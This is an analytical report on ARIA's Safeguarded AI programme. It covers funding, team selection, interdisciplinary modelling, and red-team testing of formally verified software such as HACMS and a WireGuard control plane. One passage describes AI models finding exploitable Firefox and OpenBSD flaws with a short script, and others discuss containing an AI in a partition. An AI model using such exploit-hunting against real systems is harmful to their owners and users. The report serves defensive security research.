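ARIA pays all of a project's eligible costs. If it paid only 80%, a team with a £3m project would have to find £600,000 elsewhere, and small firms and independent researchers would often drop out. Applicants may still offer their own money, and ARIA counts it towards the strength of a proposal, which gives richer organisations a small advantage.

ARIA normally requires more than half of a project's costs and staff time to be in the UK, because British taxpayers fund the agency. A foreign team can get an exception if it is uniquely qualified and its work would clearly benefit the UK. The rule narrows the choice of teams in a subject with so few specialists.

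Teams own the software they build and any tools they make along the way. ARIA wants hospitals, grid operators and software companies to use the verified components, and ownership gives teams a reason to turn them into products and support them for years.

Teams must publish every specification and proof, so that outsiders can check what each team has proved and what it has assumed. A machine-checked proof about a program usually contains the program or a detailed model of it, so a company may find it hard to publish the proof while keeping its code secret. Before signing the contract, each team should agree with ARIA exactly which files it will publish.

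The last term is meant to stop teams from shelving their results. If a team has taken no steps towards selling or deploying its system within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else, or require the team to release the code openly or under a permissive licence. The condition is weak, since a few meetings with a possible customer might count as steps. It also takes effect late, because the projects end in November 2027 and ARIA could not use this power until November 2028, almost a year after the programme is due to close. Someone at ARIA will need to keep track of the projects until then.

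The red team has a different kind of contract from the blue teams. Blue teams have research funding agreements because research can fail despite honest effort. The red team sells a service, and ARIA pays it as it delivers its reports. No organisation may work on both the red team and a blue team.

### What the money bought

ARIA offered £20m in total. It planned for 3 to 6 blue teams at £2.5m to £3.5m each and a red team at £2m to £3m. The smallest version of this plan would cost £9.5m and the largest £24m, which is more than ARIA had offered. At mid-range prices, £20m would pay for the red team and five blue teams, with £2.5m left over. A wide range in the number of teams is useful because a director who has to fund six may fund one that nobody strongly supports.

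ARIA expected a blue team to have two to four people and to budget up to £200,000 for computing in each eight-week cycle. Allowing for planned breaks, about seven cycles fit into the 15 months, so computing could take £1.4m of a £3m award. The remaining £1.6m would fund three people at about £427,000 per person per year. That has to cover overheads as well as salaries, but should let a team compete with AI companies for staff.

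ARIA actually funded eight projects for £22m. ARIA's programme page does not name them. It describes them as ranging from the containment of AI agents to the protection of code on millions of Android devices. It also leaves open whether the £22m includes the red team. There are three possibilities:

| What the £22m covers | Average per blue team | Total with the red team |
|---|---|---|
| Eight blue teams only | £2.75m | £24m to £25m |
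| Seven blue teams, with the red team as the eighth project | £2.7m to £2.9m | £22m |
| Eight blue teams, plus the red team | £2.4m to £2.5m | £22m |

The first is the most likely, because ARIA calls all eight "research projects" and had planned to buy the red team's work as a service. In every case, ARIA funded more blue teams than the six it had planned and went at least £2m over its offer. That suggests Ammann liked the proposals, though it is little evidence of their quality.

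The red team also has to cover the extra blue teams, though ARIA had asked it to prepare for three to five at once. A £2.5m fee spread over seven cycles comes to about £71,000 per blue team per cycle with five teams, and about £45,000 with eight.

A smaller rolling call followed. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* advertises it with the original figures of £20m and 3 to 6 teams, but these don't show how much money is still available. Innovate UK Business Connect is a better guide and says ARIA expects to fund a small number of projects this way. Applicants who met the 31 October cut-off were due to hear on 30 November, so a winner could start in January 2027 with 11 months left in the programme. On the same schedule, a team applying by the end of January would start in April with eight months left. ARIA's original call set a minimum of ten months, so the October batch may be the last that fits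 unless the programme runs longer.

### Selection by panel

The Alignment Project chose its first projects in two stages. Staff assessed more than 800 short applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. According to UK AISI, its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers studied the full proposals, a moderation board considered them, and 60 won funding.

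A two-stage application process saves applicants a lot of work. If a short application takes two days and a full one takes ten, 800 short applications and 101 full ones take 2,610 days, whereas 800 full ones would take 8,000. ARIA limited the work in another way, by using a single stage with a five-page application.

The institute's help with drafting is good for newcomers. A mathematician who has never written about AI safety may have an excellent idea but explain poorly why it matters. But staff who have spent weeks improving a proposal will probably want it to succeed, so it is sensible for others to make the final assessment.

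The Alignment Project, which used a panel, took 163 days from its deadline to its announcement, whereas ARIA, which used a single decision-maker, allowed 30 days from deadline to decision. Much of the difference comes from the number of applications and the time spent on coaching, so it is a poor measure of how much time a single decision-maker saves.

### One £18m award and its conditions

In June 2025, Dalrymple, then Programme Director, invited proposals for a very different contract, the £18m machine-learning award. A single British nonprofit would do all the research. Companies and universities could not host the work because ARIA doubted that they would meet its standards for governance and security, but they could help create a separate nonprofit with its own board.

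Applicants had up to 10 pages for the science and up to 40 for the organisation. The main conditions and questions were:

- The board's only mission would be to make sure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served humanity.
- Applicants had to explain how they would choose and replace board members, and what would give those members an incentive to do the job properly.
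- Important features, such as nonprofit status, had to be as hard to change as possible.
- No restructuring, spin-off or exclusive licence could separate the inventions from the mission.
- The organisation needed world-class cybersecurity to prevent leaks of trained models and of ideas for algorithms.
- Funders other than ARIA had to promise at least £3.6m, a fifth of ARIA's award.

These conditions differ from those of the cybersecurity call because publishing a new way to train powerful AI might help anyone, including people who would misuse it, while publishing the proof of a secure server helps defenders. ARIA therefore let applicants propose how they would handle intellectual property. The outside money was meant to make the nonprofit less dependent on ARIA, which planned to stop funding it at the end of 2027. After that, only the nonprofit's own constitution could hold it to its mission,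 so it made sense to devote 40 pages to the organisation.

Some of the conditions would have been hard to enforce, since almost any board could say it was serving humanity. A ban on exclusive licences is much more useful, because a court can tell whether somebody has broken it.

The two-year schedule was also too short for the organisation to hire staff, build strong security and do the research. If setting up had taken six months, a quarter of the time would have gone before the main work began. The plan was never tested, because ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025, the month it was due to choose a winner.

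### One director or a panel of peers

Both ARIA and the Alignment Project ask experts to read proposals, but they differ in who decides and on what basis. At ARIA, one person can reject a good proposal because it duplicates another, or risk funding an unusual one that would get a low average score from reviewers. That person also works with the teams afterwards and has to deal with the consequences of the choice. This arrangement suits both a toolkit whose parts must fit together and the cybersecurity projects, whose targets change every eight weeks.

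A director risks favouring one school of thought. In ARIA's *Funded projects*, 9 of the 22 theory projects (41%) have terms from category theory in their titles, such as "string diagrams" and "profunctors". The programme's need for a common language explains some of this, and the list also includes learning theory, Petri nets and supermartingales. The share among applicants may have been just as high, because a call that uses category theory attracts people who work in it. ARIA would have to publish the mix of rejected proposals to show whether the selection favoured category theory.

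Peer review still depends on taste, and experts disagree with one another. Suppose two experts comparing a pair of proposals agree on which is better 77% of the time, when they would agree 50% of the time by chance. If an AI model agreed with the experts less than 77% of the time, using it to sort a large number of applications would add more noise.

An agreement rate of 77% sounds respectable, but it leaves a lot to chance when a fund is selective. Suppose also that the two experts score every proposal and that each set of scores follows a bell curve. If they agree on a proportion *A* of pairs, the correlation between their scores is

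ρ = sin(π(*A* − ½)).

With *A* = 0.77, ρ is about 0.75. If each expert picks 60 proposals out of 101, as the Alignment Project did in its second stage, they will have about 49 in common. If each picks the best 10 out of 100, they will have only about five in common, so the other five winners will depend on which expert the fund asks.

Averaging several opinions helps. If a panel of three replaces each expert, and the panellists' errors are independent, the correlation rises from ρ to 3ρ/(1 + 2ρ), or 0.9. The two panels would then share about seven of their ten choices. Averaging would help much less if the panellists had all trained in the same school, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. They would also agree more often, which could make a biased selection look reliable.

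A director can get most of this benefit with little effort. Two small groups of reviewers from different disciplines could each rank the proposals before seeing anyone else's view. Proposals that both groups rank near the top are safe to fund, unless they duplicate one another. The director's judgement is most useful where the groups disagree, and ARIA should record the reasons for each of these choices at the time. In late 2027, it could compare the projects the director picked with those that both groups had ranked near the top.

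## Bringing researchers from different disciplines together

A programme can pick excellent teams and still produce results that don't fit together, because its researchers mean different things by "model", "proof" and "finished work". The differences are clearest when specialists from several fields describe the same machine.

### One power grid, four descriptions

Suppose batteries hold a grid's frequency near 50 hertz (Hz), and their controller must keep it within 0.2 Hz of that figure. A control engineer writes an equation for the deviation *x*:

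d*x*/d*t* = −0.5*x* + *w*.

The first term is the batteries' correction, and *w* is the disturbance from changing demand. If *w* never exceeds 0.1 Hz per second in either direction, the correction at *x* = 0.2 is as strong as the worst disturbance. A frequency that starts inside the band therefore never leaves it.

A probabilist objects that demand has no fixed maximum, and replaces *w* with random noise. If the deviation then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 Hz, the limit is four standard deviations away, so the frequency spends about 33 minutes a year outside the band and is certain to leave it eventually. The engineer proved that it never leaves, and both results are correct under their different assumptions about demand.

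A programmer sees a loop that reads a meter and sends commands, and wants a proof that covers every run of the code. The programmer might prove that each command takes effect within four seconds of the reading. That theorem is sound, but the engineer's equation assumes no delay. If the batteries supply all the correction, any delay longer than π seconds (about 3.1) makes the frequency swings keep growing.

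A regulator asks who measured the 0.5 and the 0.1, whether an independent inspector could repeat the measurements, and who is responsible if there is a blackout. The regulator also asks whether the 33 minutes are spread over a thousand harmless dips or come from one long failure, which the probabilist's figure does not show.

| Specialist | Works with | Accepts as proof | Publishes in |
|---|---|---|---|
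| Control engineer | Equations of motion | A stability theorem, then trials on equipment | Engineering journals and conferences |
| Probabilist | Random processes | A theorem about a distribution | Mathematics journals, sometimes after years |
| Programmer | Code and its possible runs | A proof that a machine has checked | Conferences with fixed deadlines |
| Regulator | Duties and evidence | A case that survives inspection and appeal | Rules, guidance and decisions |

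Publication habits can hurt the careers of young researchers who work across fields. A researcher who spends a year translating the engineer's equation into the programmer's notation may have nothing that either field would publish. The funder therefore has to pay for that year and count the translation as a result.

One approach is to put two disciplines in the same project. SAGEflex, one of ARIA's applications projects, pairs Thomas Morstyn, who studies power systems, with Jakob Foerster, who studies machine learning. They want AI to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. According to the University of Oxford, grid operators have not adopted the most promising learning method because it offers no safety guarantees. The team is writing safety specifications and a graded set of test problems. The test problems help the two disciplines collaborate, because a machine-learning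 researcher can work on them without first becoming a power engineer.

### ARIA's theory teams

Most of ARIA's 22 theory projects come from logic, mathematics and the theory of programming languages. ARIA's team page also lists projects on learning theory, on protocols for machines that communicate, and on algorithms borrowed from quantum simulation. Alessandro Abate at Oxford and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham study certificates for controllers, which is close to control engineering. Fernando Rosas at Sussex studies how coarse a model can be before its simplifications mislead. The philosopher David Corfield works on causality and on the logic of possibility and necessity. No power engineer, doctor or regulator leads a project. ARIA left knowledge of particular industries to its applications teams.

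Four people belong to two teams each, which is an easy way to connect projects. Abate and Giacobbe link three projects on verification, and Matteo Capucci and Owen Lynch link category theory with logic and probability. Nobody on the list belongs to both the verification group and the category theory group. However, Ammann cites an April 2026 paper in which Capucci and David Jaz Myers, another category theorist, study how to combine Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to certify stability. Work like this is better evidence of contact between disciplines than a shared meeting.

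The theory area's dissertation-length definition has to cover how people write a model, what the model means and how a computer stores successive versions of it. Myers, at Topos Research UK, was supposed to integrate everybody's formalisms, which John Baez called "a huge job" on his blog, Azimuth. When Dalrymple narrowed the plan in late 2025, three parts remained: software for programming with category theory, a general framework for building systems from smaller ones, and example applications. This made integration feasible, mostly by reducing the number of disciplines that had to fit together.

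Several pieces of this work are public:

- Sophie Libkind and Myers described the framework in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025).
- The Topos Institute has CatColab, software for building models together.
- The programme's notebook had three posts by September 2026.
- One of them introduces alifib, an experimental language and proof assistant that runs in a browser, in which the programs are diagrams.
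- HASH has released Petrinaut, an open-source tool for drawing and simulating Petri nets.

The full definition was due in September 2026. That month, ARIA still described it as an intended output, and no public copy seems to have appeared by early December.

Of the first 18 theory projects on ARIA's September list, 11 were active and 7 had closed. Jade Master's original project was one of those that closed, but Master now leads another team in the programme, with £279,000 from ARIA. According to Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, that team has taken on specialists in Petri nets and in the control of random systems. HASH's tool, Petrinaut, already uses the team's first method for checking models. This is the clearest case so far of one team's tool using another team's theory.

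### The case for category theory

A category consists of objects and the permitted relationships between them. *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (Wolchover, 2026), a report for Quanta Magazine, gives an example of why that helps. In ordinary modelling software, the number 35 might mean 35 dollars, 35 people or 35 doses of a drug, and nothing stops a modeller from adding them together by mistake. A model that records what each number counts and which operations are allowed on it prevents this error.

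Libkind and Myers's framework, DOTS, is more ambitious because it covers both wiring systems together and replacing a detailed model with a simpler one. Suppose a battery can deliver 0 to 7 megawatts and its simple model allows 0 to 10, while a generator delivers 20 to 27 and its simple model allows 20 to 30. Adding the simple models gives 20 to 40, which covers the true range of 20 to 34, so the swap is safe. This is obvious for addition but far from obvious for random systems with feedback, where a general theorem about when the swap is safe would save each team from proving it again.

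In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) suggests another reason for the bet: software based on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and also easier to verify. In a comment there, Capucci says the theorists are mostly combining known methods, such as model checking, probabilistic languages and program verification, and that the new part is doing all of it at once. If Capucci is right, the programme depends more on combining these methods carefully than on making a major discovery.

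One precedent is StockFlow, modelling software that Nate Osgood developed with Baez and others. Osgood, a computer scientist who worked on Canada's response to the pandemic, was frustrated that modelling software did not let experts from different fields combine what they knew. StockFlow represents groups such as susceptible and infected people as boxes, and movements between them as arrows. Specialists can model different parts separately, such as how poverty affects infection, and the software combines their models.

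### What the Petri nets add

The common language that appears most in the programme's public work, stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets, came from aviation safety researchers rather than category theorists. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed it at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to calculate the chance of a mid-air collision. Aircraft move continuously, people and machines both control them, and collisions are too rare to measure by observation alone. A power grid run by AI has much the same features.

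An example in Ink & Switch's notebook combines knowledge of sales and physics in one diagram. A gas supplier refills a customer's nitrogen tank after every 8 units the customer draws. A sales planner would find this sensible, but a physicist knows that liquid nitrogen also boils off. If the customer draws 7 units and the rest evaporates, the customer can't draw the eighth unit that would trigger a refill, so production stops for good. Even a plain Petri net, without times or probabilities, exposes this fault.

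A computer can find such faults by listing every state the diagram can reach. This doesn't work when the gas level is a real number that falls continuously, because there are infinitely many levels. HASH, whose tools the notebook post describes, calls formal guarantees for these richer models an open research problem. Simulation can still estimate risks, and special sampling methods help with very rare ones, but it does not provide proof.

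Category theory has not yet contributed much here. Engineers could draw and simulate these nets for two decades without it, and for now most of what HASH's users can do with Petrinaut comes from that earlier work. Master's team hopes to prove theorems that let people analyse large nets piece by piece, which would be a real gain.

### Doubts about the bet

Baez hoped in 2011 that category theory would improve climate models. Wolchover reports that it has made no progress there, partly because the models already work, even though scientists joined their parts without much mathematical rigour. Amar Hadzihasanovic, who leads one of ARIA's theory projects, says that mathematicians usually tell a model's owners it would be better if they rebuilt it on sound principles. The owners then ask how long that would take, and the answer is discouraging. StockFlow has not yet spread among epidemiologists,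 although Osgood teaches it to students.

Grid operators and hospitals also have software that works well enough most of the time, so ARIA should expect the same answer from them. Its best reply is that AI agents can now do much of the rebuilding. But AI could also translate directly between the languages engineers already use, which would weaken the case for a new common language. The common language would then mainly be useful for checking that a translation had kept the original meaning.

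The subject is hard for outsiders to learn. In *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, a Topos Institute seminar talk, Nachmany (2026) aimed for a "40% technical-level" but still asked listeners to know about double categories, monoidal categories and several kinds of map between them. That was fair for category theorists, but a power engineer would need a year of preparation or a very good interface. Even Quanta had to correct an article that called a certain object a category.

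Funding can also end when the person in charge loses faith in the mathematics. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) recounts how the start-up Symbolica hired several category theorists after an investor put in another $30m. Its founder still preferred a different approach, and after long disagreement some of the theorists lost their jobs. Non-disclosure agreements prevent them from giving their side. Safeguarded AI has had directors who believe in its approach, so it faces the opposite risk that nobody in charge may want to hear that it is failing.

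Baez, whose own mathematics helped inspire DOTS, chose not to join, mostly for ethical reasons. Mathematics this general can serve harmful projects as easily as good ones, and Baez's work on modelling epidemics has already been used in AI, which nobody had planned. Capucci accepts the risk but thinks that staying out would waste the privilege society gives to academics. Neither argument is about whether the method works, and Baez had "no idea how successful it will be".

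### Learning from people who run supply chains

Researchers can't work out from first principles how a drug company decides where to send a scarce vaccine, so HASH's staff asked people in the industry. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes more than 100 in-depth interviews they held during 2025 with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies.

Leah Pickering, who leads this research, spent over a decade in the industry and helped to design and manage AstraZeneca's vaccine distribution in Britain and the EU, according to HASH's *Leah Pickering*. An interviewer who has done the job can tell when somebody is describing the official procedure instead of what really happens. Pickering (2025) published early findings in *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* in April, after the first 35 or so interviews, while the modelling was still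 under way.

Much of what the planners knew was not written down. They kept the reasons for decisions in their heads, settled trade-offs in meetings and used spreadsheets to connect their companies' systems. They also corrected forecasts by hand, for example where Covid had distorted past sales. Anyone who modelled only the official software would have missed much of how companies decide who gets the medicine.

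ARIA wants to make AI safe to use where a person must now check each step, but many of those interviewed did not want full automation soon. They wanted to check, approve and edit an AI's decisions before they took effect. When they could not see the reasons for a recommendation, they often redid the analysis themselves, even if the AI was rarely wrong. A proof certificate might not change that habit unless planners can read what it guarantees. HASH sells software for such work, which is a reason for some caution, although this finding does little to support the case for autonomous AI.

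HASH then worked with Oxford and other ARIA-funded teams to turn the processes into mathematical models. For medicines that must stay between 2 and 8°C, the model would include the expected temperature on each leg of a journey, the alternative routes, how fast the product spoils, and whether replacement stock exists. One safety rule is that the AI must never recommend an action that increases the risk of a temperature breach.

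That rule is clear to a shipping manager, but a mathematician would notice that it gives no way to weigh risk against delay. Suppose the normal route carries a 1% risk of a breach but will take an extra week, while another carries a 1.2% risk and would deliver tomorrow. The rule forbids the faster route even if patients will run out of medicine this week. Somebody has to go back to the planners, and to doctors, and ask how much extra risk is acceptable to deliver a week sooner. A programme should therefore budget for a second round of interviews after the mathematicians have tried to write the first answers as formulas.

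Persuading 40 companies to talk is harder than conducting the interviews, which take little staff time by the standards of research. If each interview takes five hours, including preparation and notes, 100 of them take 500 hours, or a little over three months of one person's work.

### What meetings can do

In May 2021, mathematicians from the Topos Institute and elsewhere met AI safety researchers online to look for shared ideas. The sessions ran for three hours a day on six days over three weeks, with short lectures, exercises to help strangers talk, and shared documents for questions. Hirsh, a category theorist and the meeting's official recorder, judged in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* that it succeeded in bringing the two groups together, but also noticed that the same conversation kept going wrong.

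A safety researcher would pose a practical problem, such as how to control an AI. A category theorist would often respond by questioning the concept, asking for example whether a thermostat controls the room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathised with the theorists but rarely heard them then offer a tool. Hirsh also saw people with unmuted microphones talk over those who had politely muted theirs. The suggested remedy was a second meeting at which both sides would try the abstractions on real problems.

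Spivak, Libkind and Myers all lectured at the summit in 2021 and later joined the same ARIA-funded team. Dalrymple had recorded a conversation for the summit's introductory material. The summit may have helped bring them together, but the field is so small that they could easily have found one another anyway.

ARIA's own meetings are larger. Baez counted 50 category theorists and software engineers at a gathering in Bristol in August 2025 and 60 people at a week-long one in Edinburgh that November. At 40 hours per person, the Edinburgh meeting took 2,400 hours, more than one person works in a year. That much time is reasonable when teams have to agree on an interface between their tools, but it is a lot for talks that people could watch at home.

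The Guaranteed Safe AI Summit brought researchers, funders and industry experts to San Francisco for two days in March 2025. Seven of its nine listed speakers had already written the 2024 framework paper together, so the talks did little to introduce new disciplines, though the breakout sessions may have done more. The FMxAI conferences on formal methods and AI have a similar purpose, and Open Collective's *Atlas Computing* shows expense accounts for two events, the later in June 2026.

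Fellowships work more slowly, by placing a person from one discipline among people from another for months. Before joining ARIA, Ammann co-founded and led PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, which applies other disciplines to AI risk. Martinez Suñe, the programme's Science and Technology Lead, helps to run another fellowship, AISAR. Two careers are weak evidence, but a fellowship ought to produce people like these, who can talk to researchers in several fields and later have the authority to connect them.

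| Method | Cost | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Online summit, 2021 | 18 hours per person, plus staff | New contacts, few shared tools |
| Week-long project meetings, 2025 | 2,000 to 2,400 working hours each | Topos demonstrated its software to other teams in Bristol |
| Guaranteed Safe AI Summit, 2025 | Two days per person, plus travel | Organisers considered a second event |
| FMxAI conferences | Not found | At least two events |
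| Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars | $10,000 a year, or about $40 per live attendance | Steady small audience |
| Fellowships | Several months' pay per person | At least one founder now runs a programme |
| Team-matching platforms | A website and somebody to run it | Not found |

Attendance is the easiest measure to collect but the least informative. Organisers would learn more by asking participants a year later whether they had written anything with someone they met. Matching platforms tend to introduce researchers, such as a logician and a power engineer, just before a funding deadline, when neither has time to learn the other's terminology.

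Seminars are the sensible start for a director with little money. The next step should be a small workshop on one problem, such as the battery controller, where each specialist must write down the assumptions that the others have to meet. It helps to have money ready to fund any work that comes out of the workshop. In 2024 Miyazono reported that a small-grants scheme had given $40,000 to a workshop on "boundaries" so that the organisers could pass it on as grants.

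### How failure shows

The first sign that teams from different disciplines are not working together is that each publishes steadily in its own journals, cites its own field and thanks the programme in a footnote. A director can check for this once a year by counting the papers that use a definition or theorem from a team in another discipline. Citations alone are a poor measure, because a team can easily cite another's work out of courtesy without using it.

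A common language can fail, even with many papers published about it, if only its authors use it. Petrinaut's examples come from HASH, and the person reported to be teaching StockFlow is one of its creators. Neither fact is alarming for a young tool. A fair test would be whether a power engineer from outside the programme could model a real substation within a week, using the documentation and no help from the developers.

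Social scientists are especially likely to join too late. ARIA created a separate area for social questions six months after it published the programme's design. In its later call, it asked economists, lawyers and political scientists to help make sure the systems are designed so that the public can govern them. ARIA was right to ask for this, but their work has to come early enough to change the mathematics.

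Suppose the specification language can express only a limit on the total expected harm from a chemical plant. One design exposes 10,000 people to a 1 in 10,000 risk each, and another exposes 100 people in one village to a 1 in 100 risk each. Both designs are expected to harm one person, so the checker accepts both or rejects both. A lawyer or a political scientist would have noticed on the first day that the language can't distinguish widely spread risk from risk concentrated on a few people. Adding that distinction then would have meant changing a definition, while adding it two years later means changing the database, the interfaces and every proof that depends on them.

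## Testing whether the proved systems hold up

A program that has been proved to meet its specification may still be insecure if the specification leaves out something important, if attackers do something the proof's writers never considered, or if part of the trusted computing base is faulty. ARIA therefore has a separate team attack each system that its cybersecurity teams have proved. The plan builds on a US military programme whose proved software survived such attacks, and it assumes that AI can write proofs several times faster than people did in that programme.

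### How a proved system can still fail

Weak specifications are common. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, asked AI models to write programs with proofs, then inspected five random successes for each programming language and source of problems. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. The proof checker had accepted all of these programs, so in roughly a quarter of the sample AI had correctly proved something other than what the task's author meant. These were test problems, and engineers would check the specification of a real system, such as a bank's login, more carefully, but it would also be much longer.

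A threat model describes what an attacker can do, and cars show how quickly one can become outdated. In 2010 Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that anyone who plugged into the diagnostic port under the steering wheel could replace the software on all of a car's computers. In 2011 they did the same without touching the car, as Fisher, Launchbury and Richards recount in *The HACMS program* (2017). They got in through Bluetooth, the car's built-in phone connection, a repair shop's computer, and a doctored song for the CD player. This answered the possible objection that a person sitting in the car can do plenty of harm anyway. Nobody had proved anything about these cars, but any security proof that assumed outsiders could not reach the internal network would have become worthless, even though its mathematics was still correct.

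CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof, had faults in its trusted base. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs found by testing various C compilers with random programs, and a few were in CompCert. Those few were in an unverified front end and in CompCert's model of the hardware. Six years of processor time revealed no errors in the verified middle part of CompCert, but every other compiler tested had errors in that part. The zlib attack described in the first section similarly found faults only in Lean's runtime and in code the theorems didn't cover. Attackers with little time should therefore start with the unverified code and assumptions that a proof relies on or leaves out.

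Some attacks bypass the software altogether. In its call, ARIA claims that defenders can gain the advantage in "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending data to running code. The term excludes tricking staff, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with supply chains and measuring physical signals from a machine. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. So even if every program had a perfect proof, 60–70% of the cost would remain, and probably more, because attackers would switch methods.

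### What HACMS proved and what the attackers achieved

The best evidence that proofs help comes from DARPA's HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers worked on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots. Before the researchers changed anything, professional attackers spent six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

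The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved three properties of the whole system:

- It is memory safe, which rules out faults such as the stray read in the 100-byte program.
- It discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually gets to the motor controller.

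The last property does not cover jamming, because a jammed message never reaches the quadcopter.

The attackers had another six weeks and all the source code, but they failed to break in. They had to work by radio. Physical access was not allowed, because remote attacks can hit many vehicles at once. The researchers also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

In the next phase, the researchers added an unverified camera program, running on ordinary Linux, to the computer that communicated with the ground. The verified seL4 kernel kept Linux and the critical code in separate partitions. This time the attackers began with full administrator control of the Linux partition, but in six weeks they could not break out of it or disrupt the flight. In one test they attacked from inside the partition while the quadcopter was in the air, and destroyed the camera program without affecting anything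 needed for flight.

Boeing set up the helicopter's software in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. seL4 was only slightly slower than a comparable unverified kernel. It took 227 processor cycles to pass a message, the speed measure that matters most for such kernels, while the unverified kernel took 206.

In the last phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep an aircraft inside a set area. The helicopter stayed in its area even after a dishonest mechanic loaded malware, and even with a camera that arrived infected.

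These results are strong because the attackers had broken into the original vehicles and had full knowledge of the new ones. It is harder to tell how much the proofs contributed, because the original quadcopter had no security and the researchers also gave it a new processor, a new operating system and a programming language that prevents many memory errors. A careful rebuild without proofs might have defeated some of the same attacks. DARPA could have measured the difference by sending the attackers an unverified rebuild as well. The account also comes from insiders, since Fisher created the programme and Launchbury and Richards worked at DARPA.

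### What HACMS leaves open about AI

None of the proofs covered a component that had learned its behaviour from data. The unverified camera program is the closest comparison to an AI. The researchers protected the rest of the aircraft from it but did not make the program itself more reliable.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep an AI inside its partition, but an AI is usually there because somebody wants to use its output. If an autopilot steers by what an AI reports about obstacles, a false report can crash the aircraft even if the AI never leaves its partition. A geofence limits the damage, as the gatekeeper does in the water-tank example, because it stays in force whatever the AI recommends. It works because engineers can define the boundary of a test range, which is much easier than defining the boundary of acceptable medical advice.

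The attackers also worked before AI could find software flaws on its own. ARIA's call reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Another Claude model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. ARIA's essay on the call describes a simple method, in which a short script prompted the model to read each file, look for an exploitable flaw and check that the exploit worked.

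Proved systems will therefore now face a harder test than six weeks of attack by human experts. AI attackers can search for flaws with little effort. They would also fail if HACMS's specifications and assumptions were right, but they are more likely than human experts to find any obscure error in them.

### ARIA's eight-week cycle

Each ARIA blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving it secure against a stated specification and threat model. The red team can view this work throughout, so it can prepare attacks before the component is finished. It attacks in the seventh week and writes a report on what it tried, what happened and how to reproduce any successful attack. In the eighth week the blue team studies the report, decides what to improve and agrees its next target with ARIA.

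ARIA wants the red team to test the whole assurance case, including the specification and the assumptions, which is wise given where CompCert and the zlib port turned out to be faulty. But the schedule is tight. HACMS allowed six weeks for each round of attacks, while ARIA allows one week for all its blue teams. If there are eight blue teams and the red team splits a 40-hour week equally, each system gets five hours of the full team's attention. Preparation and AI tools will make up for part of this. ARIA could also stagger the cycles so that one blue team finishes each week. With eight teams and eight-week cycles, each system would then get a full week of attack, but the teams would find it harder to meet between cycles.

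Even a full week without a break might mean little. Suppose a system has a serious flaw with probability *p*, and the red team would find such a flaw with probability *d*. If the attack finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls from *p* to

*p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*).

If a system has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, a clean report from a red team that finds 90% of flaws lowers that chance to 9%. A clean report from a team that finds 10% of flaws lowers it only to 47%.

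ARIA can estimate *d* by having someone outside both teams plant flaws in copies of the systems, such as a missing condition in a specification, and counting how many the red team finds. Philipp's test of AI-written proofs, described in the first section, worked in a similar way. Without an estimate of *d*, nobody can tell whether a system survived because it was strong or because the attack was weak.

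ARIA should also record whether each successful break came through the specification, the threat model or the trusted base. If most came through specifications, the teams would need more help from the people who will use the software. If most came through the compiler, they should extend their proofs to the compiled program.

ARIA scheduled the first attack for mid-October 2026 and the second for the week of 8 December. It says on its page for the call that it will announce the funded teams "in the coming months". No results from the first cycle seem to have appeared by early December. The third cycle should end in mid-February 2027, and a workshop will follow. That workshop would be a natural time to publish the first results, including the failures.

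### A WireGuard network from threat model to assumptions

ARIA's call gives the control plane of a WireGuard network as a worked example of a target. WireGuard is software that sends encrypted traffic between devices. Each device keeps a list of the other devices it may communicate with and their cryptographic keys. The control plane writes these lists for the whole network and updates them when somebody adds a device, changes a key or withdraws access. Companies increasingly use such networks to control who can reach their cloud systems and critical equipment.

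The threat model assumes that WireGuard's encryption works, so the attacker targets the control plane. The attacker may read or alter its messages, try to register an unauthorised device, or take over a legitimate device and use it to reach other devices, possibly after the network has revoked the compromised device's access.

Suppose a water company's policy lets an engineer's laptop connect to a pump controller and to nothing else. The specification might require that one device appear on another's list exactly when both are registered and the policy allows them to connect. If the specification used "only when" instead of "exactly when", a control plane that gave every device an empty list would pass.

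The blue team first proves that the rule holds for a network with no devices. It then proves that each kind of event, such as registration, approval, a key change, a policy change or revocation, keeps the rule true if it was true before. The rule therefore holds after any sequence of events, so the team does not have to examine every possible history of the network.

In the seventh week the red team looks for a gap between this theorem and the real network. Suppose a thief steals the laptop, and an administrator revokes its access while the pump controller is offline. The control plane removes the laptop from the controller's list in its own database, so the theorem still holds. But the controller still has the old list and will accept the laptop if the thief can reach it directly.

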